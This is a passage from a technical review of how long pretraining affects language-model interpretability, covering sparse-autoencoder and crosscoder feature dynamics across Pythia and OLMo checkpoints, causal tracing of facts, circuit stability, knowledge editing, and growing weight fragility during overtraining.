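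Two SAEs trained on the same real activations with different random seeds also learn partly different dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens of text. With more text, the share of features that failed to reappear under a new seed fell at first, then levelled off above zero.

Another weakness of interpretability scores is that a clearly labelled feature may hardly matter to the model. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues removed two groups of long-lasting features from Pythia-160M (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). Removing 32 features with clear labels raised the loss by 0.001 nats (the usual unit of loss). Removing 19 features with unclear labels, many of which responded to garbled characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91 nats. The second estimate is very uncertain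 (95% interval 0.06 to 2.55), but it illustrates how a list of clearly labelled features can leave out much of what the model relies on.

### How overtrained the public checkpoints are

Most of the public checkpoints come from the Pythia and OLMo models. Each of Pythia's 143,000 training steps used about 2.1 million tokens, so Pythia-160M reached 20 tokens per parameter after about 1,500 steps and was overtrained for the remaining steps.

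| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter at the end | Share of training before 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 299.9 billion | 1,870 | 1% |
| Pythia-410M | 299.9 billion | 730 | 3% |
| Pythia-1B | 299.9 billion | 300 | 7% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | 2,500 | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 299.9 billion | 43 | 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B | about 4 trillion | 550 | 4% |
| Pythia-12B | 299.9 billion | 25 | 80% |

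Pythia-160M finishes training with almost the same number of tokens per parameter as Llama 3 8B. OLMo-1B has a higher ratio, though lower than SmolLM3-3B's, and no model in the table comes near the 80,000 of LFM2.5-350M. Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B are barely overtrained, so their results mainly apply to training close to compute-optimal.

### Which features appear late

To follow a feature through training, researchers have to recognise it at each checkpoint, which is difficult with separately trained SAEs because their dictionaries differ. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint t has its own encoder and decoder, but all checkpoints share the same list of active features:

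f = ReLU(Σₜ Vₜxₜ + b)

x̂ₜ = Wₜf + cₜ

Here xₜ is the activation that checkpoint t produces for a given token. The crosscoder's loss penalizes the length of each active feature's direction at each checkpoint, so training shrinks the direction toward zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. The lengths therefore show when each feature appears and disappears.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B for *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites many contexts. Features that peaked later tended to get higher ratings,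 but the correlation was only 0.31, so peak timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings.

Specific types of features in Pythia-6.9B followed the same order. Features that respond to the previous token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a phrase is repeating, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. At step 100,000, a model of this size has trained on only 30 tokens per parameter, so nearly all of this happened before training went far past compute-optimal.

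Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) described a similar order in an earlier study, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They trained a series of SAEs on Pythia-410M checkpoints, rather than a crosscoder, and started each SAE from the previous one. Features for single tokens, such as "century", were present from the beginning, while features for concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. They took the passages that most activated a feature in the final model and measured how similar the activations for those passages were to one another at earlier checkpoints. For concept features, the similarity rose and then stayed stable. Choosing the passages from the final model biases the test toward finding improvement, but features that blurred again late in training should still have shown a decline.

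In the closest thing to a direct test, *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. The model was close to compute-optimal at 33 billion tokens, with about 28 tokens per parameter, and had seen about 2,500 per parameter by 3 trillion. They looked for features that help the model match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They measured a feature's effect by setting it to zero and recording how far the model's preference shifted toward the wrong verb. To see when the feature mattered most, they divided its effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints compared.

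In Pythia-1B, a feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had essentially no effect at 1 billion tokens. Its effect at 4 billion tokens made up 18% of the total across the three checkpoints, and its effect at 286 billion made up 82%. The model's accuracy on the task had already passed 90% by 4 billion tokens, so its features kept changing after its performance had levelled off. Early features often detected word fragments such as "-ans", and features that the researchers couldn't interpret tended to lose importance. OLMo-1B followed the same pattern over a longer period. Abstract features, such as one for plural nouns that name jobs, were still emerging as training continued to 3 trillion tokens.

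In the one run that goes from near compute-optimal to heavily overtrained, late features became more abstract, but there was no sign that they became harder to interpret. The evidence is thin because Bayazit and colleagues hand-labelled only the ten most important features per checkpoint, for one kind of grammar task, and the learning rate changed during the run along with the token count.

They also found that some features merged. At 6 billion tokens, the multilingual model BLOOM-1B had many features specific to one language. By 341 billion tokens, the most important features for French, English, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more, although Hindi and Arabic shared less with the others. Merging leaves fewer features to separate, whereas under premise 2, longer training should add to the crowding.

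The output head is also learning, which further complicates measuring a feature by its effect on the output. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the weights of the output head instead of to activations. In the three Pythia models they studied, the head reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. At step 512, a simple classifier could tell from Pythia-6.9B's activations whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia-1B reached 1 billion tokens just before this reorganisation and 4 billion just after it. Some of the features that seem to emerge between those checkpoints may therefore have existed before the output head could use them. This is less likely to explain the later changes in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B.

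The output head stayed well organised during overtraining. By step 1,000, classifiers could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from Pythia-160M's output weights. Their median accuracy rose from 0.50 at the start of the run to 0.87 at the end. OLMo-2-7B's head developed more gradually, and most of its features emerged late.

### Early features and their changing directions

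The features that last longest seem to be among the first to form. Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features by whether they were active on the same tokens. In the smaller model, 51 features remained recognisable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation, as did 49 in the larger one. At step 1,000, before either model had reached 20 tokens per parameter, 73% of these features were already present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one.

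Replacing all 51 persistent features in the final Pythia-160M with their average values raised its loss by 0.90 nats. Replacing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 nats, though the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. As training went on, the loss increase from replacing the persistent features grew in Pythia-160M, apart from a dip at step 120,000. In Pythia-410M it stayed high but did not grow steadily. A longer-trained model may depend more heavily on its early features, which would make accidental damage to them more harmful, but so far this trend is clear in only one very small model.

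These features kept their meaning while their directions changed. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 into the final SAEs for Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features entirely. Xu and colleagues also found that directions kept changing after features had formed, as did Ge and colleagues. A dictionary that fits one checkpoint may therefore fit another badly, even when both checkpoints represent the same things.

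This weakens a result in *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the SAE's labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, compared with over 99% at the end. The model learned a great deal in between, but its activations also turned toward the directions on which the SAE had been trained, so some concepts that seem to be missing early on may have been present in a different direction.

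Many of the narrower features in Stecher and colleagues' study seemed to die between checkpoints. This may be partly because the SAEs had so little training data. Each was trained on at most 256,000 activations, while the two crosscoder studies used 400 million and 800 million tokens. If SAEs with different seeds find different features even in the same activations, a feature that disappears between checkpoints may be one that the next SAE failed to find. The result for lasting features is more reliable, since their number varied by no more than 12% across repeats with different seeds.

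### A layer where the autoencoder failed

The clearest case of features becoming harder to find comes from the last layer of Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues found 612 active features there at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000. By the end of training, replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing it with the layer's average output. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely helped. Throughout this period, the model's loss on held-out text kept falling.

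The activations in that layer had collapsed into a few directions. The effective number of directions in which they vary, calculated with an entropy formula like the one for effective features, fell from 84 at step 80,000 to 13 at the end. SAEs are designed for activations in which only a few of many features are active at a time, so an SAE has little to separate when activations vary in only 13 directions and all are in use at once.

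The collapse began after about 1,050 tokens per parameter. Pythia-410M showed no similar collapse, and the SAE still found about 580 active features near the end of its training. But that training stopped at 730 tokens per parameter, short of the ratio at which the smaller model's collapse began. The cause could be overtraining, the smaller model's size, or both. Crosscoders worked on a middle layer of OLMo-1B at 2,500 tokens per parameter, which suggests that overtraining alone doesn't cause this kind of failure throughout a network. The last layer of OLMo-1B's late checkpoints would be a better comparison.

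In the other three layers of Pythia-160M that Stecher and colleagues examined, the total number of active features fell by about 14% between step 10,000 and the end of training. If premise 2 were right, we might expect the number to rise. However, they counted only features that were active on at least 0.5% of tokens, and a feature for Marie Curie would be too rare to be included.

### Late features may be too rare for the dictionary

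A weaker form of the same bias affects every SAE, because adding an entry for a common feature lowers the loss more than adding one for a rare feature. In the simplest version of the model Michaud and colleagues use, every feature needs one entry and is either fully present or absent. Leaving out a feature that is present with probability p adds p to the average loss, while including it adds λp, so including it lowers the loss by p(1 − λ). The best dictionary with N entries therefore contains the N most common features.

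If longer training adds mostly rarer features, a dictionary of fixed size could miss most of the new ones. The features that researchers have studied emerging late in training are fairly common ones, such as grammatical categories. These are legible, but we can infer little from that about whether a rarely mentioned person or place also has a clear feature.

The usual scores would not necessarily reveal the omission. Reconstructions from Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders mostly raised the model's loss by less than 0.2 nats, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. In Giles Thomas's GPT-2-style models, doubling the amount of training text lowered the loss by about 0.09 nats. A crosscoder that adds 0.2 nats could therefore cancel as much improvement as two such doublings provide and still count as accurate.

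Fixed dictionaries also make overlap harder to measure during training. Ge and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each crosscoder feature had to itself, then added up the scores. The total first fell, then rose around step 1,000, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. A large increase in interference should have lowered the total, so this is mild evidence against growing overlap. But the total can't exceed the number of dimensions, and a perfectly even arrangement reaches that limit with any number of features. The total therefore indicates how evenly the features share the space, and it leaves out features missing from the dictionary.

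### Comparing models from different generations

SAEs still work on recent models, so overtraining doesn't make most features impossible to find. The *Llama Scope* suite has 256 SAEs covering every layer of the heavily overtrained Llama 3.1 8B, and dead features were rarely a problem. Google has released a similar suite for its Gemma 2 models. It is much harder to tell whether features in these models are somewhat less clear than those in GPT-2 or Pythia, because scores from different suites aren't directly comparable.

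One reason is that the suites differ in size and design. Activations in Pythia-160M have only 768 dimensions, so 50 active entries may capture a different share of them than in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma 2 dictionaries range from about 16,000 entries to a million, and larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better. On the same Llama model, switching from the basic SAE design to top-k cut the number of active entries from around 150 to 50 while explaining at least as much variance. The suites were also trained on different kinds and amounts of text, which affects how many of their features would reappear with a new seed.

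Activation outliers, directions with unusually large values, can distort variance explained even more. If one such direction accounts for 90% of a model's variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly and captures half of the remaining variance scores 0.95. On a model without an outlier, an SAE that captures half of the variance scores only 0.5, though it is no worse at finding ordinary features. Outliers can make scores misleading even within a single training run. In a middle layer of Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues found that the effective number of directions fell from 160 at step 10,000 to 6 at the end of training. The SAE's score could have risen over that period without it recovering any more features.

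The definition of explained variance can also differ. Variance normally measures distance from the average, but the formula in *Llama Scope* divides the reconstruction error by the total squared length of the activation. Reproducing the average activation, which is the same for every token, therefore raises an SAE's score. *Llama Scope* also leaves out the activations on the markers at the start and end of each document. A fair comparison would train SAEs on both models with the same settings and text, then compare them at the same added loss and at the same number of active entries.

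Studies of model size have a similar problem. Sawmya and colleagues applied their Pythia-12B SAE dictionary to smaller Pythia models after rotating the activations to match. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the labelled concepts, while Pythia-410M activated about 95%. This gap could reflect size or overtraining, because the smaller models in the Pythia family are also the more overtrained ones. The rotation may also fit the smallest models less well. The dictionary allowed only one active entry per question, so a poor fit could make most questions activate the same few entries.

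The strongest claim that interpretability improves with scale comes from models designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes models with an added component that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder. The team trained this component using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. As training compute increased over a thousandfold range, concept predictions became more accurate and a greater share of each prediction passed through the concepts. So greater capability doesn't have to make a model less legible, at least when the model is also trained to be legible. But ordinary models aren't trained this way, and more compute usually means more parameters as well as more tokens. The main model, Steerling-8B, had about 170 training tokens per parameter,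 less than a tenth of the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

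## Can facts and circuits still be located in heavily trained models?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find whatever features a model has. In localization, they start from one answer, such as "Warsaw" for Marie Curie's birthplace, and identify the layers, attention heads or directions whose activity causes it. (Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways.) Researchers can still do this in heavily trained models, and common facts become easier to read as a model trains on more text. But an answer usually depends on several layers at once, and knowing where a fact shows up is little help in predicting where an edit will work.

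### Causal tracing on one fact

The standard method, causal tracing, comes from work by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-style models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three kinds of run:

1. The model processes the normal prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the activations.
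2. The researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for the Space Needle's name. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The noise stays, but the researcher copies one saved activation, from one token at one layer, back into the run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the probability that the third run recovers:

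effect = p(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be about 0.4, and that activation would carry much of what the model needs to answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. Researchers often restore the feed-forward outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the method identifies a group of layers rather than a single one.

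On average, the effect in GPT-2 and GPT-J peaks at the last token of the subject's name, in the early to middle feed-forward layers. The usual explanation is that these layers add information about the subject to its activations, and attention in later layers carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

Individual facts vary more in where tracing locates them. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9 for many of them. Those are the layers that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT usually change. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. GPT-J's results were scattered even though it had only about 70 training tokens per parameter, so similar scatter in a newer model need not come from overtraining.

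### Circuits within a training run

A circuit is the smallest set of attention heads and feed-forward layers, with the connections between them, that can do a task more or less on its own. To test one, researchers corrupt everything outside it and check that the model still gives the right answer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit had to keep at least 80% of the full model's performance.

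The best-studied task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this to shift attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while another group of heads lowers the probability of "John".

The heads that do these jobs change during training. One name-mover head in Pythia-160M took on its role after 4 billion tokens (about 25 per parameter) and abruptly stopped at 30 billion (about 190 per parameter). Other heads took over, and the model's performance held up. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much of the performance depended on each step of the procedure. From the circuit's formation to the end of training, at 1,870 tokens per parameter, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the procedure's final step. A list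 of heads made at one checkpoint can therefore be wrong at a later one, but a researcher who looks again will find the same procedure.

The components that made up a circuit changed more in the smallest Pythia models, but these are also the most overtrained for their size, so the two effects can't be separated. The number of components in a circuit fluctuated during training without a clear trend. All four tasks were simple enough for small models, and none required recalling a fact.

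*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied factual recall using 160 facts, such as capital cities and film directors. They compared 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and the final model at 2.7 trillion, or about 390 tokens per parameter. At each checkpoint, they worked backwards from the predicted tokens and kept only the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

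The number of heads that contributed only to particular answers increased from 11 to 99, and these heads were the least stable. The overlap between the final set and the set at the previous checkpoint was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets, though the two checkpoints were 1.9 trillion tokens apart. All 32 feed-forward layers contributed throughout, and their roles changed less. But Hakimi and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a single unit, which could hide a lot of change among its neurons.

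This is the best evidence that longer training makes facts harder to locate, since recall ends up involving nearly four times as many heads. Some of the increase just reflects the model learning the answers, because the first checkpoint had only about 3 tokens per parameter and could not yet answer reliably. The method still found the active heads at every checkpoint, although tracing a fact to just one or two heads would be harder in the final model.

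Two other studies suggest that much of the circuitry for recalling facts forms before a model has learned most of them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that the attention circuits for recalling facts about individuals developed during a plateau, before the model's recall began to improve. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) followed models through further pretraining and found that the mix of head types in their circuits settled after an initial phase.

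New parts of a circuit can still appear very late in training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models copy a label that recurs in the prompt and give no label when none recurs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the attention heads that copy labels already mattered at 21 billion tokens. The ability to give no label when none recurs appeared only between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, at hundreds of tokens per parameter. Overtraining can therefore change a circuit without hiding it.

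### Frequent facts become easier to read

Researchers can also ask whether a simple formula can read a fact from the activations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this for relations such as "plays the instrument". Let s be the activation for the subject, say Miles Davis, at a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. Close to one example, s₁, a first-order approximation gives:

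F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J(s − s₁) = Js + [F(s₁) − Js₁]

J is the matrix of derivatives at s₁, which describes how the output changes when s changes slightly. The right-hand side has the form Ws + b, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Merullo and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation, rescaled W, and tested whether the same formula worked for other subjects. In their main test, they used the formula to change the activation for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar". The causality score is the share of such changes that produce the intended answer.

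They compared these scores with the number of times each subject and answer had appeared in the same training sequence. For OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, they counted at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score. Scores averaged more than 0.9 above about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The threshold for GPT-J was about 2,000.

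The stage of training had little effect on whether a relation was readable. Relations that were frequent enough at 41 billion tokens were already readable, and others became readable once they had appeared often enough. At a constant rate, pairs that appear together 100 times in the first 41 billion tokens will have appeared together about 4,900 times by 2 trillion, which is above even OLMo-1B's threshold.

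Relations above the threshold still had high scores when OLMo-1B reached roughly 1,700 tokens per parameter, which counts against the idea that overtraining hides the facts a model has stored. If crowding made facts harder to read, relations that were readable early in training should have become less readable as the model stored more facts. For any given fact, more exposures seem to help readability more than any extra crowding hurts it.

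However, longer training also teaches a model rarer facts, which start below the threshold. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together 21 times on average. A heavily trained model could therefore have more relations that this method can read than a lightly trained one, but also more facts that the model can recall and the method can't read.

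OLMo-1B needed about four times as many exposures as OLMo-7B, perhaps because a smaller model has less spare capacity. But GPT-J also needed more exposures than OLMo-7B, despite having fewer training tokens per parameter, and three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the other differences. We can also read an answer at a middle layer without knowing which weights put it there.

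### Do newer families recall facts in the same place?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers had the largest effect, as in the original causal tracing work. In Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, often larger than that of the feed-forward layers.

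A second test gave a different answer. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's activations but kept the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at its corrupted value. If the model needs that layer, most of the recovered probability should disappear. They applied this test to the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated:

| Model | Where restoring had the largest effect | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing feed-forward |
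|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | early feed-forward | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | early feed-forward | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | early attention | none | 84% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on feed-forward layers. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can get around a single severed attention layer. They instead blocked five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next words were related to the subject. Blocking early attention this way substantially reduced the count in Qwen2.5. But it also did so in Llama 3.2 3B, and counting related words is a cruder measure than checking the answer. Together, the two tests suggest that Qwen2.5 relies on both early attention and feed-forward layers.

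Token budget is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Llama 3.1 8B is heavily overtrained, yet it shows the same feed-forward pattern as GPT-J. GPT-2 Large, from 2019, shows a strong effect in early attention. The DeepSeek models mostly follow the pattern of their base models, Llama or Qwen, which suggests that the pattern forms during pretraining and survives later training.

Choe and colleagues also compared feed-forward layer size, number of heads, attention type, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these accounted for the pattern on its own. Nobody has isolated the effect of training data, so the cause is still unknown.

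Facts aren't consistently more scattered in newer models, either. *Moir* (2026) traced the feed-forward layers of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models. The effect was most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo 2. In Llama 3.1 8B it peaked at layer 4 of 32. If overtraining scattered facts, the effect should be more spread out in Llama than in OLMo 2, whose 7-billion-parameter version has less than a third as many training tokens per parameter. The position in the prompt where the effect peaks is more consistent across models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), which traced rules rather than simple facts, found the strongest effect at the last token of the subject in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models.

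### More than one route to an answer

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested whether a single layer holds a fact, as a peak in a tracing plot can suggest. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model needed no further processing of the prompt's subject (here, Merkel's name). On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

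They then tested which of the earlier layers were necessary by replacing the activations at each layer they wanted to skip with activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer's processing of Merkel's name. The remaining paths averaged about 6 steps in Llama and 8 in Qwen, counting the input embedding as a step. A third of Llama's paths and more than three-quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

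When Hochman and colleagues allowed the path to end later in the network, they found a different working path for over 80% of the facts in each model. These alternative paths were longer and deeper. This redundancy could make a fact hard to change. But the alternative paths appeared only under intervention, and the researchers don't know whether the models normally use them. They also didn't test a lightly trained model or earlier checkpoints, so we can't tell whether the redundancy comes from long training.

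Edited models sometimes revert to the old fact. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B and then put text about the old answer before the question. The model often gave the old answer, which they traced partly to attention heads in later layers. They had selected cases in which this could happen, so their rates don't apply to edits in general. The added text usually named the old answer, so some of those heads may also have been copying it from the prompt.

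### Finding a fact and editing it are different problems

It seems obvious that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues tested this by using ROME, which changes one feed-forward layer, to give GPT-J false answers for the 652 facts they had traced. They repeated each edit at nine different layers and scored its success as a fraction of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

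score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding each fact's tracing effect at each layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

Since editing worked at nearly every layer, most of that variation probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

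Tracing shows where the model carries information while it answers, but an edit can override that information at many layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed by changing any step the answer depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there.

A scattered or unstable trace therefore doesn't mean a fact will be hard to edit. A researcher can try several layers on a sample of facts and use the one that works best. Even a sharp peak doesn't guarantee that an edit there will succeed.

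Later work on newer models mostly agrees. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B at every layer. For each model and dataset, one fixed layer worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where Gemma 3's best fixed layer had a success rate of 85%, compared with 93% for the best layer per fact and 68% for the layer chosen by tracing. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random, so it has some value as a rough guide. GPT-2 XL's best fixed layer had a slightly lower success rate than Gemma 3's on the same texts, at 83%, so these results give no sign that newer models lack a good layer to edit.

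How closely tracing and editing agree varies by model, at least when researchers average over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Across layers, tracing and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. A high correlation between layer averages can be consistent with Hase and colleagues' result, which is about whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose where to edit it. For a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95.2% editing success at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers.

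Localization may be more useful for limiting damage to other facts than for making an edit succeed. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) responds to Hase and colleagues by selecting individual neurons instead of whole layers. On GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3, its method outperformed editing methods based on causal tracing, most clearly in leaving other facts unchanged. The method also changes the weights in a different way, so some of the gain may not come from better localization.

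## Do longer-trained weights break more easily, and is the token count the cause?

Every edit changes weights that the model also uses for other things. If longer training makes those weights more fragile, the same edit will do more damage in a heavily trained model, whichever layer the researcher picks. Experiments with random noise and with fine-tuning (further training on a new task) show that longer-trained models are more fragile. But much of the fragility seems to appear when developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and no experiment has fully separated the effect of that change from the effect of the extra tokens.

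### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six public checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, using 180,000 example requests and responses. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following. Benchmark scores had kept rising during pretraining, but the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

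This decline is called catastrophic overtraining, and the token budget at which it begins is called the inflection point. For OLMo-1B, that was about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,100 per parameter. A loss of 2 or 3% is too small to be catastrophic, but any loss is surprising because the later checkpoint was the better model to start with.

The decline also depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the longest-trained checkpoint again scored lower than earlier ones.

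The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be safe, or this one may not have been trained for long enough. At 3 trillion tokens it had seen only about 410 tokens per parameter, a ratio OLMo-1B passed at about half a trillion tokens, long before its own decline. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 15 trillion tokens to reach the inflection point, and Llama 3 8B, with 1,875 tokens per parameter, would be just short of that point. Nobody can check this on Llama 3 8B, because Meta hasn't released its intermediate checkpoints.

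All of this comes from same-run comparisons, so the later checkpoints also had lower learning rates.

### Fragility in matched runs

To remove that confound, Springer and colleagues used their matched runs of very small models, in which the learning rate always fell to zero. They added random noise to the finished weights and measured how much the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose on ordinary web text. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's initial weights, so every model received noise of the same size.

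The increase grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. The paper calls this progressive sensitivity, meaning that a weight change of fixed size does more damage the longer a model was pretrained.

Progressive sensitivity leads to catastrophic overtraining if the damage grows faster than the model improves. Suppose three models trained on increasing amounts of text have losses of 3.50, 3.40 and 3.35, and the same noise raises those losses by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The losses after the noise are 3.55, 3.50 and 3.55, so longer training helps at first and then hurts, which gives a U-shaped curve. Springer and colleagues found such curves for the 30-million-parameter model, and with stronger noise the curve turned upward at a smaller token budget. With weak noise, the loss might not start to rise until the budget is very large, so a loss that hasn't risen doesn't show that sensitivity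 has stopped growing.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, covering mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. At a fixed learning rate, models pretrained for longer lost more general ability. How far fine-tuning moved the weights depended on the fine-tuning learning rate but hardly at all on the length of pretraining, so the longer-trained models lost more ability even though their weights had moved about as far.

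Practitioners normally tune the learning rate for each model, and a lower rate might compensate for the extra sensitivity, but it did so only sometimes. Springer and colleagues show results for six tasks with the rate tuned this way. At large pretraining budgets, general ability still declined in four of them, and performance on the new task itself declined in two.

Independent work supports part of this. *The Butterfly Effect*, a study of how small disturbances alter a training run, found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable in both the older language model BERT and newer text-generating models. Longer pretraining had the opposite effect in small image models, so the result may not hold for every kind of network.

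Noise and fine-tuning are not targeted edits. Springer and colleagues suggest that model editing and unlearning might have the same problem, but they did not test either one.

### A linear model of growing fragility

Springer and colleagues also proved that fragility can grow with training in a very simple network. The network multiplies its input by two matrices in turn and is trained to imitate a fixed d × d matrix. This target matrix consists of d separate features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Earlier work had shown that such a network, started from small weights, learns the features roughly one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them the longer it trains.

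Now add random noise of size γ to every weight. In the idealised version of the model, learning feature n before adding the noise changes the final loss by

−σₙ² + 2dγ²σₙ

The first term is the error that disappears because the network has learned the feature. The second is extra damage, since the noise now disturbs weights that carry the feature. Learning the feature reduces the error overall only if σₙ is greater than 2dγ².

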